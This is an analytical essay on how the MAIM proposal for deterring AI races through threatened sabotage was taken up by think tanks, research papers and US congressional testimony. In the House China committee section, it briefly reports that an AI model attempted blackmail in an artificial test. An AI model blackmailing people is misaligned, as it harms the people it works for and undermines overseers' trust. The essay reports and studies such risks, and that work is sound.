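Delaney's definitions make the 25% hard to interpret. He presents it as the chance that these pressures slow AI by at least six months, but his second condition already includes a delay of that length. The chance of the delay is therefore 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, whether or not Washington then gives way.

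The estimate also leaves out the outcome Hendrycks and colleagues most want, in which a government foresees sabotage and never begins its bid. No sabotage would then take place, so Delaney's second condition would fail. He recognises that Washington might hold back for this reason but assigns that outcome no separate probability. His 25% therefore covers only coercion that works after an attack, and including the chance that the threat alone would be enough could raise the total.

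Readers of the Delaney article on Substack offered very different numbers. One put the three conditions at 90%, 95% and 70% for milder sabotage such as hacking, which multiply to about 60%. The same reader gave a 20% chance that China would resort to direct strikes, which would lower the product to about 13%, though the reader wrote 17%. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as sabotage. Governments already hack one another, so it is fairly safe to predict that they will hack AI projects, but much less certain that hacking would stop a superpower.

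This reader expected low-level sabotage to persist for a few years, then stop working once training became cheap enough to hide. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years. A second reader thought 70% was far too high for the first condition. In this reader's view, Chinese leaders are career party officials who find the idea of superintelligence outlandish, and their technology executives can always assure them that China is only a little behind.

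Delaney does not say whether MAIM would be desirable. He thinks the answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with and without extra time, and how good a future shared with China would be compared with one dominated by the United States. He therefore gives separate advice to people who favour MAIM and people who prefer an American race. For the first group, he repeats some of the paper's most distinctive measures, including putting data centres in isolated places and keeping security weak enough for a superpower to breach. For the second, he suggests hardened sites and a firm promise to retaliate. He recommends only a few measures to both groups, including research on AI safety and on ways to verify an agreement.

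Delaney's article would not exist without the paper, but the measures Delaney recommends to everyone already had the support of people worried about AI, who had long favored them for other reasons.

### Resilience as an alternative

RAND's researchers moved from criticising MAIM to proposing replacements, most of which would make AI projects harder to sabotage. Under Mazarr's proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI, keep up with its rivals, and protect its AI industry and society against attacks and accidents. This protection would include dispersing and concealing AI facilities, which is nearly the reverse of what MAIM requires.

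Mazarr accepts that fear of a rival's superintelligence could provoke a preventive war. He thinks this fear will probably stay manageable because superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and because discoveries will take years to turn into usable power. There would then be no single moment when a rival had to strike or submit. He expects a series of smaller dangers instead, such as criminals using AI to attack infrastructure, and destroying another country's data centres would do little about those.

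He also argues that MAIM reverses the nuclear logic it is based on, because peace would depend on each side's readiness to strike first rather than its ability to retaliate.

One weakness of resilience is that a well-defended American project would reassure Washington but could alarm Beijing, which would lose its main way of stopping the project. This may not matter much if progress is gradual, but if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about automated research, strong defences would help the leader pull away. Mazarr relies on promises of restraint to calm the rival, but admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

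He says American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay ahead, while most Chinese experts see a gradual contest with no moment of defeat approaching. If he is right, MAIM was not yet the default condition in early 2026.

Karl Mueller, who also co-wrote RAND's first commentary, published *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* with Frelinger on 27 April (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). They warned that an all-out race would endanger the United States if governments believed that the first state to reach AGI would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Like Mazarr, they drew on the Cold War and proposed a more resilient AI industry. They wanted to deter conflict without disrupting American progress, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of disruption to restrain the leading state.

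In July 2026 RAND published Brian Jackson's argument for resilience, which did not depend on sabotage. He suggested that countries and companies better able to withstand disruption caused by AI might overtake those that had reached advanced AI first. His argument gives governments a reason to adopt much of Mazarr's programme even if they think a foreign attack on their data centres is unlikely.

### Shared reasoning without the name

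RAND also produced the clearest example of analysts discussing the same danger without using the term. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a volume of papers, published in September, that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Its editors included Jim Mitre, whose Senate testimony in March had come close to MAIM's reasoning. In their summary and introduction, the editors describe how a race to AGI might lead to preventive attack, but they never mention MAIM, Hendrycks, Schmidt or Wang.

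Miles Brundage, formerly a policy lead at OpenAI, warned that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Mueller added that the belief could be false and still cause an attack. This meets the first half of the test of shared reasoning, that a bid for decisive advantage may provoke a strike. Mueller did not accept the second half, that the bid is therefore unsafe and states should give it up. He instead set out three ways for a state to avert the attack: defend its AI projects, threaten retaliation, or reassure the rival with measures such as transparency and shared technology.

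Mueller had co-written a commentary on MAIM six months earlier, so the name was not left out through ignorance. The editors may have wanted to frame the subject in their own terms, and introductions seldom cover earlier proposals in full. The absence of the name is weak evidence that a group of analysts had not considered the idea.

Two of the contributors disputed assumptions that MAIM relies on. The political scientist James Fearon argued that AGI would not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, because a perfect first strike or missile defence would be extremely complex, nobody could test it realistically, and the other side could respond with decoys and other countermeasures. Sarah Kreps saw the greatest danger in the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, and suggested that a faster and more open race might be safer. MAIM would instead prolong that period and make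 much depend on how well each side judged the other's progress.

Perry World House also published one of the more dismissive assessments, *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (24 November 2025), by Erica Lonergan, who teaches at Columbia University. Lonergan cites MAIM as an example of "hype" among technologists and doubts that a state can deter the development of something it cannot yet describe or reliably detect. She adds that if everyone expects superintelligence to bring an enormous advantage, no threat may be enough to stop them.

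Hendrycks and Khoja have a partial answer, since their version of deterrence works by making the project fail, and a state has little reason to pursue a prize it cannot win. But even a small chance at an enormous prize may seem worth the money. Lonergan leaves some room for MAIM, allowing that threats to data centres, energy supplies and access to chips might influence a rival's choices, though she thinks states have a better chance of deterring particular military uses of AI.

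### Analysts who reject the finish line

Other think-tank writers see AI competition as a long-term effort in which MAIM hardly arises. CNAS's *Rethinking the Global AI Race*, published on 21 July 2025, rejected comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the moon landing because AI has no clear endpoint, and described a long effort to bring useful tools into schools, businesses and the armed forces. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* likewise criticised the view of the contest with China as a sprint to AGI, and recommended treating it as a marathon to spread AI through the economy.

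If these writers are right, no country will cross a line that leaves its rivals helpless, so no rival will have a strong reason to sabotage it just beforehand. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, CNAS opposes the Manhattan Project as a model, but because it thinks the model is based on a misunderstanding of what the countries are competing for, not because rivals would attack such a project.

On 29 July, CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States promote its AI infrastructure and applications around the world while "preserving its edge at the frontier". Hendrycks and colleagues could accept much of this under the competitiveness part of their strategy. It would conflict with MAIM only if preserving that edge turned into a bid for sole control of superintelligence.

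### How far the tests reach

| Work | Date | Names MAIM | Would a bid for dominance provoke sabotage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehman and colleagues, RAND | March 2025 | Yes | Doubt that the threat is credible |
| Pethokoukis, AEI | May 2025 | Yes | Takes no position |
| Wildeford and Delaney, IAPS | 2025 | Yes | Possibly, but not reliably |
| Kreps and colleagues, RAND and Perry World House (summary and introduction) | September 2025 | No | It could, according to Brundage and Mueller |
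| Lonergan, Perry World House | November 2025 | Yes | Takes no position; doubts that threats would stop development |
| Delaney, IAPS | December 2025 | Yes | More likely than not, if China expects to lose its power |
| Mazarr, RAND | Early 2026 | Yes | It could, but gradual progress makes this less likely |

Six of these seven works name MAIM, but that proportion can't be generalized to think tanks as a whole, because most of the six are well known in this debate for discussing MAIM. They also come from a small circle, with Mazarr, Delaney and Mueller each contributing to two. RAND's AGI initiative, which co-commissioned the September volume, has received money from Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, both prominent funders of AI safety work, though RAND says donors do not influence its findings.

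The table shows that analysts at several institutions knew the proposal and took it seriously enough to argue with it, but not how often others ignored it. It includes no work from the Federation of American Scientists, Chatham House, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Carnegie Endowment or the Council on Foreign Relations, so it supports no conclusion about them. To measure silence fairly, a researcher would have to choose reports from each institution by subject and date, before knowing whether they mention MAIM, and then search the full text, including the notes.

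## Research papers and later strategy proposals that build on it or set it aside

MAIM is easier to trace through research papers than through think-tank commentary because researchers usually cite the work they draw on. Some papers are about MAIM or build on it, and about as many mention it only once.

### Moving the line earlier

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if it is built in the near future. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in Time in 2023 for an international treaty to halt frontier AI, with signatories willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MAIM doesn't require a treaty, but both proposals depend on governments being able to spot a dangerous project and stop it in time.

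David Abecassis examined that assumption in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), published on 11 April. He drew seven conditions for successful deterrence from earlier work on the subject, including a study by Mazarr:

1. A state cannot take the forbidden step without crossing a red line.
2. Its rivals can monitor that line.
3. They can explain clearly where it is.
4. They are able to carry out their threat.
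5. They are willing to do so.
6. The harm they threaten outweighs what the state hopes to gain.
7. The state takes costs and benefits into account.

Abecassis thinks MAIM does worst on the first three. Hendrycks had suggested drawing the line at fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this is about the last moment when anyone could react, and that companies will approach it by handing over a little more of the research each time. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model can do, and a foreign intelligence service knows less than they do. Abecassis also finds it circular to rely on the threat of sabotage to win inspections, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

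Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do enough damage. If an attacker corrupts a training run, the developer can restart from the last good version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. He also describes tabletop exercises, one of them linked to the *AI 2027* scenario, in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides slowed down, but he had not yet seen an exercise in which sabotage stopped AI development. He admits that the sample is small. It gives some support to the forecast that rivals will attack each other's projects, but not to the hope that this will make them hold back.

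A state that expects to gain lasting dominance may accept a delay. Its rivals would then have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, whereas deterrence by denial works by making the act itself fail. Abecassis warns that punishment carries a much higher risk of escalation.

In a reply to him that September, Hendrycks and Khoja argued that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races despite the threat, because that state must spend heavily to protect its project and reveals its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. They may be right, but the threat would still have failed to deter that state.

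Abecassis would keep deterrence but draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in data centres. Other governments can watch factories and large buildings more easily than software. Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop bids for dominance while other AI work continues. Abecassis's version would prevent advanced AI from being developed at all, and he accepts that this would delay some of its benefits.

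### One of four futures

In May, two of Abecassis's colleagues, Barnett and Scher (2025), published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which sorts the ways governments might respond to advanced AI into four scenarios and lists about 400 research questions across them. In one scenario, "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep AI progress slow by threatening one another's projects. Barnett and Scher credit a version of this scenario to Hendrycks and colleagues and write that it "may be a default", which is more cautious than the original paper's heading.

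Their preferred scenario begins with an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and leads to an international halt. The other two are a US government project that seeks control of AI worldwide and a "Light-Touch" world much like the present one. They rate the risks of each:

| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
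|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. They rate Threat of Sabotage better than a national project in two columns and no worse in the others. They give it a higher risk of war than continuing as now, but lower risks of misuse and of losing control. They still consider it unacceptably dangerous, as they do every scenario except their own.

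Barnett and Scher think the stability of deterrence by sabotage depends on how well states can see each other's AI projects, how much they can damage those projects, and the "breakout time", meaning how long a state would need to move secretly from permitted work to a dangerous capability. Rivals have to notice and respond within that time. States could lengthen it by dismantling data centres or chip factories, much as the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty had countries scrap warships. They could also allow more monitoring of each other, as the Treaty on Open Skies did by permitting reconnaissance flights. Barnett and Scher observe that with enough of these additions, the arrangement would look a lot like their Off Switch. They are mainly interested in the threat of sabotage as a stage on the way to an agreed halt.

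These papers raise two problems that the think tanks had mostly not discussed. Sabotage may work less well each time, because the victim fixes the weaknesses that the last attack exposed. Also, even if the United States and China convincingly gave up trying to dominate each other, either might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

### An alternative to racing

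In their July paper *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that states have a better option than racing. They begin with the usual case for racing, which treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. A state scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. A state therefore scores higher by racing whatever its rival chooses, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0.

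Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these numbers overrate racing. They lower the score for a mutual race to 1, and the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because even a state that gets to AGI first may fail to dominate the others, partly because rivals might disrupt its project. Only the order of the scores matters, and these changes alter it. A state now gains nothing by racing if it expects its rival to hold back, but it still does better to race if it expects its rival to race. Each side therefore needs a way to keep the other from starting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer two, deterrence and cooperation, and use MAIM as their model of deterrence.

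They expect MAIM to be temporary. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge data centres, and sabotaging buildings cannot stop that progress. A delay could still give researchers time to make AI safer. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves later wrote that MAIM should hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

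The standoff could also break down before then. If AI projects became very hard to hack or infiltrate, missiles would be the only threat left, and a government that wrongly believed its rival was training a new system at a particular site might fire on that site. MAIM also works only if leaders already expect sabotage, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a worry from nuclear strategy that someone always "doesn't get the word".

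They also object that states locked in mutual deterrence might train their best AI to outwit and overpower foreign rivals, which could make it more inclined to seek power over people generally. They concede that governments would probably train AI to favour their own side anyway, and that the extra time might help safety research more than the rivalry hurt it. They leave open whether MAIM would be more or less likely than a race to end in nuclear war, and conclude that deterrence deserves more study but that cooperation is essential. They also direct readers to MAIM's critics, including RAND's researchers, Abecassis, and Wildeford and Delaney, so within five months of the proposal's publication academics were citing it together with the case against it.

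The exchange continued in AI Frontiers, an online publication that ran an objection by Jason Ross Arnold in August 2025 and a reply by Hendrycks and Khoja in September. Arnold fears that governments will count chips and data centres but miss advances in algorithms, such as those behind the cheap Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior American officials that January. Governments might then overlook a real bid for dominance, or attack a rival that was only building a national cloud-computing service. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they think this is true of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections. Khoja thought their reply perhaps made a better case for deterrence than the original paper. Arnold's critique is serious, but the two articles are weaker evidence of outside interest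 than they seem, because Hendrycks, the proposal's lead author, is editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers and his Center for AI Safety funds it.

### Treaties and moratoriums

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a draft of the agreement they preferred, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt advances in dangerous AI until development could continue without risking extinction, geopolitical instability or misuse, and would leave people free to use today's safe applications. It cites *Superintelligence Strategy* in its references. Barnett was also a co-author, so MIRI's three main writers on sabotage all backed a treaty within months of writing about it. Barnett and Scher had already favoured a halt in May.

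Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* whether states might accept a moratorium out of self-interest. In their game-theoretic model, two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how uncertain the technology is and, above all, how bad the two governments think losing control of superintelligence would be. The model sets the value of winning safely at 1 and allows the perceived harm of losing control to exceed 1.

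If both governments think racing would do enough harm, both pause. If they think it would do little harm, both race, especially if they are nearly level. In a third case, the leader pauses and the other state tries to overtake it. In the fourth, both would rather pause together, but each fears that the other will race. Roussel and colleagues cite *Superintelligence Strategy* in passing for one of the mechanisms that might lead states to a mutual pause.

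The model cannot show whether MAIM would do this, because neither state in it can attack the other's project. Roussel and colleagues do find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, and MAIM's threat of sabotage, if credible, might have a similar effect by making it less likely that anyone wins. The same threat could also make states more afraid of each other, which the model does not include either.

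### A version for middle powers

In 2026, a writer on an online forum proposed a much larger extension called the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy. Countries would set up an international body to gather most of the world's advanced computing power into a few secure sites and develop AI there. To stop development, a minority of perhaps 30% of member states could switch off the computers remotely, and as a last resort a single state could attack a site. The sites would be far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend for data centres.

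The proposal builds on MAIM but gives every member of the international body, rather than a few great powers, some power to stop a project, including one run by the body itself. The writer urges France, Britain and the European Union in particular to form a coalition, protect their nuclear forces and announce in advance what kinds of AI development might lead them to intervene. The warnings would apply to everyone, including the United States.

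This part of the plan also draws on *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay by the technologist Eric Drexler in AI Prospects. Drexler argues that states can use strategic pressure, without demanding concessions, to overcome obstacles to deals that benefit both sides.

The writer's main objection to ordinary MAIM is that equality in AI would not end the competition. Two states with equally good AI could still race to automate their factories and armies, and each would be tempted to remove human oversight that slowed it down. Monitoring would also get harder, because counting chips would not show how much more developers were getting from each one. If better training methods triple what developers can get from a chip each year, and improvements made after training triple it again, the same hardware does about nine times as much a year later.

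Concentrating computing power in a few places would make it easier to monitor, but it requires far more trust than MAIM does. Governments willing to give a shared institution their best computers are probably not the ones that most need deterring. Threatening an ally's data centres could also break up the coalition the plan depends on. The writer is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

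### Passing mentions in 2026

*Demonstrating Restraint*, published in February 2026, takes a single premise from the MAIM paper. It cites Hendrycks and colleagues for the claim that sole possession of powerful AI might upset nuclear deterrence and give one state a decisive advantage. It then considers the fear this could cause abroad, that the United States would use its advantage to threaten another country's survival. MAIM starts from the same fear, but *Demonstrating Restraint* does not cite the paper for its deterrence scheme.

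By June, MAIM had reached a major machine-learning conference. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) define arms control for military AI as diplomatic frameworks that limit dangerous uses, and call MAIM "a prominent example". Their definition fits the later version of MAIM that Hendrycks and Khoja describe, which includes agreed inspections, better than the basic version, which needs no diplomacy.

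Fujimoto and Benz, who work at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, also explain why such inspections would be difficult. Inspectors under a Cold War treaty measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. AI has no equivalent test that experts on both sides would accept.

In July, the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranked a "national AI deterrence strategy" tenth in importance. Despite the similar name, the strategy's purpose is nearly the opposite of MAIM's. The United States would deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI by committing itself to responses such as economic sanctions. Officials would work from a detailed, largely classified policy, and the public version would be deliberately less specific. The agenda's description of the strategy does not mention MAIM. Of the proposals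 in this debate, it most resembles the alternative that Wildeford and Delaney sketched, though they had massive retaliation in mind.

In October, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum returned to the subject with a new co-author in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The paper discusses sabotage as a possible form of preventive war and mentions the dispute over MAIM only in footnotes. They give several reasons to doubt that states would go through with sabotage: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough, and it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. They think a government might accept the kind of risk Washington took in the Cuban missile crisis if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They also write that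 China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If so, it is not yet making the bid that MAIM is supposed to deter.

### Listed more often than adopted

| Work | Use made of MAIM | What its authors favour |
|---|---|---|
| Abecassis, MIRI | Main subject | Deterrence that starts with chips and computing power |
| Barnett and Scher | One of four scenarios | An international halt |
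| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Alternative to racing | Cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence |
| Arnold, AI Frontiers | Main subject | MAIM with better monitoring and clearer thresholds |
| Scher and colleagues | Listed reference | A treaty to halt dangerous development |
| Roussel and colleagues | Passing citation | A moratorium, if states see enough danger |
| Fujimoto and Benz | Passing example | Arms control research led by AI researchers |
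| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | Building block | International control of advanced computing |
| Rendall and colleagues | Footnotes | Work on AI safety, alone and with other states |

MAIM became a standard option among people who write about strategy for superintelligence. Barnett and Scher made it one of their four scenarios within two months of the proposal, and a forum writer placed it first among existing approaches to international cooperation. By December 2025, enough had been written about MAIM for Delaney to subtitle his article "A review of the 'MAIM' literature".

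A paper can list MAIM as an option without recommending it. Authors discuss an option partly because readers will expect them to, and a well-known proposal with a memorable name is convenient to argue against. Arnold comes closest to adopting MAIM, but he thinks it would work only after major revisions. The others who examine it at length value it mostly for the time it might provide or the agreement it might lead to.

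The list also has few contributors. Dung co-wrote three of the nine works in the table, and MIRI's researchers wrote another three. Most of these authors were already worried about losing control of AI. Fujimoto and Benz's work on military systems, written at a government laboratory, is the best evidence that the name had spread beyond people with that worry.

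## Testimony and bills in the US Congress

Congress had an early chance to hear about MAIM when two of the paper's three authors, Schmidt and Wang, testified before the full House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 9 April 2025, a month after publishing it. Manish Bhatia of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, and David Turk, deputy energy secretary under President Biden, appeared with them.

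Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the committee's chairman, got the idea for the hearing from a talk Schmidt gave at the Library of Congress about *Genesis*, a book Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger, according to the official record (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Converting Energy into Intelligence*, 2025). Guthrie said he left the talk with "a sense of mission" and summed up its message as a contest between the United States and China to win "the war for AI". He also asked about an article Schmidt had written for Foreign Affairs, but not about *Superintelligence Strategy*.

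### What Schmidt asked for

Schmidt (2025), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, asked for a much larger electricity supply, a technology council in the White House and a national effort on fusion power. "We are in a race, and we must win," he wrote. He did not mention MAIM or the paper in the eight pages, or use the words "deterrence" or "sabotage".

Schmidt comes closest to the paper when he lists dangers from China, including "a monopoly leadership position or initiating preparatory attacks". The monopoly position resembles the paper's strategic monopoly. The attacks might be on American AI projects, but Schmidt does not say what China would attack or what it would be preparing for. He also recommends keeping channels open between the two governments to deal with shared dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism and accidental escalation. This is consistent with the paper, but many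 people who have never heard of MAIM give the same advice.

Schmidt's account of self-improving AI fits less well with mutual assured AI malfunction. In his written testimony, he describes systems that train on data they generate and write and improve their own code without human help, and he says "the real magic" will begin at that point. Hendrycks had suggested that fully automated AI research should trigger sabotage. Schmidt asks for safeguards that keep humans in control, but he presents self-improvement mainly as a source of discoveries.

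He was blunter in person, telling members that people in the industry thought superintelligence could arrive within a decade and that "it is crucial that America get there first". He said that if China got there first, the global balance of power would change in ways nobody could predict or deal with, and that this worried him more than Taiwan did.

Much of his testimony fits the competitiveness part of the paper. He supported making chips in the United States and warned that swarms of drones, rather than missiles and aircraft carriers, would decide a war over Taiwan. He also told Robert Latta of Ohio that the government first had to understand what China was doing at the secret and top-secret levels. MAIM depends on that kind of intelligence, since a state has to know about a project before it can disable it.

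"Get there first" is harder to reconcile with the paper, because the race to be first to superintelligence is the one contest Hendrycks wanted states to avoid. Schmidt might have meant only that America should stay slightly ahead, with rivals close behind and nobody in sole control. But he also told the committee that a lead of a few months could become almost impossible to close, which makes a small, harmless lead difficult to imagine. He had good reason to simplify, since he had five minutes to address a committee that makes energy policy, but a member who knew only this testimony would have thought he wanted the United States to win a race that, according to his own paper, would provoke sabotage. Five days later, he and his co-authors posted a revised version of that paper.

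### An argument cut short

Schmidt came closest to explaining MAIM in an exchange with Randy Weber of Texas before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Weber asked what would happen if China managed to "intercept and take over our AI". Schmidt did not expect that, but he said an attacker could "screw with the model" and ruin it. He was describing sabotage, but he did not say when or why China might resort to it.

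Weber then asked what would happen if China had better AI. Schmidt answered with an example in which he was the villain and had a six-month lead over Weber. If progress is nearly vertical, Weber could hardly ever catch up, even from six months behind. Weber interrupted as Schmidt began to call this situation "dynamically unstable." Schmidt added that it put national security at risk, and Weber turned to Wang.

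At the AI+ Expo in June, Schmidt used the same six-month gap and concluded that the state that was behind would have to consider bombing the leader's data centres. In his testimony to Congress, America was the country behind, so the same conclusion would have meant the United States considering an attack on China. He may not have intended to go that far in front of the committee. Members heard why a race might be unstable, but not what the losing country might do.

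### Wang's four themes

Wang began by saying that he had grown up in Los Alamos, where his parents worked as physicists at the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. He drew the lesson that scientific leadership is vital to national security. He did not mention that he had just co-authored an argument against a Manhattan Project for AI.

Wang grouped his recommendations under four headings: "dominate, unleash, innovate, and promote". He applied "dominate" to data rather than to strategic monopoly. He thought China was far ahead in collecting data for AI, and he wanted a national reserve of government data to help American developers catch up. The other headings covered AI agents in federal agencies, a single national set of AI rules, and the spread of American technology and standards abroad before other countries adopted Chinese ones.

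Nothing on Wang's list required the United States to be the only country with superintelligence, so his programme fits the competitiveness part of the paper more easily than Schmidt's call to be first does. Wang did, however, speak of "global AI dominance", and he told members that a Chinese lead would eventually let the Communist Party and other authoritarian governments "effectively take over the world".

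Wang also described, in passing, how a rival might disable an American AI project. Richard Hudson of North Carolina, whose home county had lost power for days after attacks on two substations, asked what an unreliable grid would mean for investment. Wang answered that training a large AI system takes a continuous supply of power, and that an adversary that could bring down the grid, by hacking or other means, would badly damage America's ability to compete or fight.

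Wang's remedy was to secure the grid. There are many good reasons to do this, including protecting hospitals and homes, but it could weaken MAIM, which works only if superpowers can disrupt each other's AI projects. Wang did not say whether a better-defended American project might alarm Beijing.

### What members asked

The first 44 members to speak did not mention MAIM, the paper or the idea that states could deter one another by threatening sabotage, and neither did the witnesses who answered them. Kim Schrier of Washington state, who spoke next, near the end, asked about power lines. The text version of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce record omits the witnesses' later written answers, where the subject may have come up.

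Cliff Bentz of Oregon, who had been reading about Oppenheimer, said the wartime scientists were trying to make a bomb and asked Wang what the equivalent goal was in AI. Wang listed uses in business, science and war. Bentz then asked the witnesses for their best argument to the public that the race was existential. Before Schmidt answered, Bentz complained that the race's goal was "not as clear as I would like". Schmidt said that within five to ten years every American would have the equivalent of Einstein on their phone, and asked, "What if that Einstein is a Chinese one?"

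Bentz invited both authors to explain the stakes as starkly as they could, but neither gave the answer from their own paper, which is that the dangerous goal is sole control of superintelligence.

Members also talked at length about where to build data centres. They discussed electricity, permits, jobs and household bills, but nobody considered how a site might affect the risk of war, though the topic could have led to the paper's recommendation to put data centres far from cities. Troy Balderson said that data centres in central Ohio would need 5,000 megawatts by 2030. Marc Veasey described new ones around Fort Worth, and others spoke of projects in Iowa, Louisiana and Pennsylvania. Schmidt advised putting the power plant next to the data centre where possible.

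Turk's testimony overlapped with the paper's nonproliferation part more than either author's testimony did. He wanted government experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to test new models before release, to keep them from helping "terrorists and rogue states". Some of this testing was already done voluntarily, and Turk wanted to make it compulsory. The proposal meets the shared-measure test, but he based it on his four years at the Department of Energy, which ended before the paper appeared.

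### Superintelligence at the House China committee

Superintelligence came up more often on 25 June, when a smaller committee, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, met to discuss AI and China. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), contains no mention of MAIM or the paper, but different people separately raised several parts of the argument.

Most of them came from Mark Beall, who runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network and helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. One was a familiar contest for economic and military advantage, which he wanted America to win. The other was a race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because developers might lose control of what they built.

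Seth Moulton of Massachusetts asked how to start working towards international limits on the most dangerous uses of AI. Beall said the US government had to decide what it wanted on three subjects, and put "strategic stability" first. He said the global strategic situation could change quickly if AI systems began inventing new ballistic missiles or missile defences. Hendrycks had given Frazier much the same reason for expecting sabotage, but Beall did not predict sabotage.

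Beall also drew nearly the same red line as Hendrycks. When Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked which line "we cannot allow the Chinese" to cross, Beall answered that the danger starts when an AI can carry out AI research and build its own successors. But he did not say what the United States should do if China got there, and went straight on to recommend that the government test advanced systems and train its own staff to understand them. He was describing when American officials should start worrying, rather than when a rival should expect an attack, which is what a red line means under MAIM.

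Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also addressed Moran's question about automated research. He wanted American intelligence agencies to find out urgently whether Chinese systems could do it, and American companies to solve the safety problems first, because nobody should want an AI that occasionally attempts blackmail to design its successor. Anthropic's own model had attempted blackmail in an artificial test. Clark also gave a competitive reason for solving these problems, saying that a country that neglected them would "lose the race".

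Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, made the bluntest remark about sabotage. Dusty Johnson of South Dakota had asked whether it was risky to build computing power overseas, and later whether too much attention to safety might slow the country down. Mahnken agreed that it might, then returned to the subject of data centres. He said that such large and valuable infrastructure was "also going to be targets", and Johnson ended his questions there.

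Mahnken's statement expresses the forecast behind MAIM, though he has no visible connection to the paper. He did not treat it as a reason for restraint. His main fear was that Americans would move too slowly because they were "worrying about all the things that could happen". He also wanted the government to slow China down, but through controls on technology and data.

At the end of her time, Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own advanced systems, and whether this would endanger the world even if America managed its own AI well. This danger is the other of the paper's two reasons for stopping a rival's project, and the easier one to defend. Tokuda had to ask for written answers, so the committee never discussed it.

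These remarks contain most of what someone would need to work out MAIM independently: AI could upset nuclear deterrence, automated research is the point of danger, a foreign project could go wrong for everyone, and data centres will be targets. But the shared-reasoning test also requires the conclusion that a bid for dominance is unsafe because rivals would attack it, and nobody at the hearing said this. Clark called winning the race "necessary", though not sufficient, and Beall wanted talks with China mainly because people might lose control of the technology.

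### Beall on bombing data centres

Beall said much more about sabotage in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The talk is undated, but Beall mentioned the Trump administration's May 2025 AI agreement with the United Arab Emirates. Beall told the audience of researchers and officials that governments might be tempted into preemptive war if they came to see artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a source of permanent advantage.

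He said people in war colleges, military journals and Silicon Valley were already proposing to solve the problem with physical attacks, including "the bombing of data centers". He called this "irresponsible rhetoric" and said it was taking hold in capitals around the world. He did not say whom he meant. Schmidt and Wang would fit the Silicon Valley description, but so might Yudkowsky, who had earlier called for airstrikes. It would therefore be unfair to treat the remark as a definite reply to MAIM.

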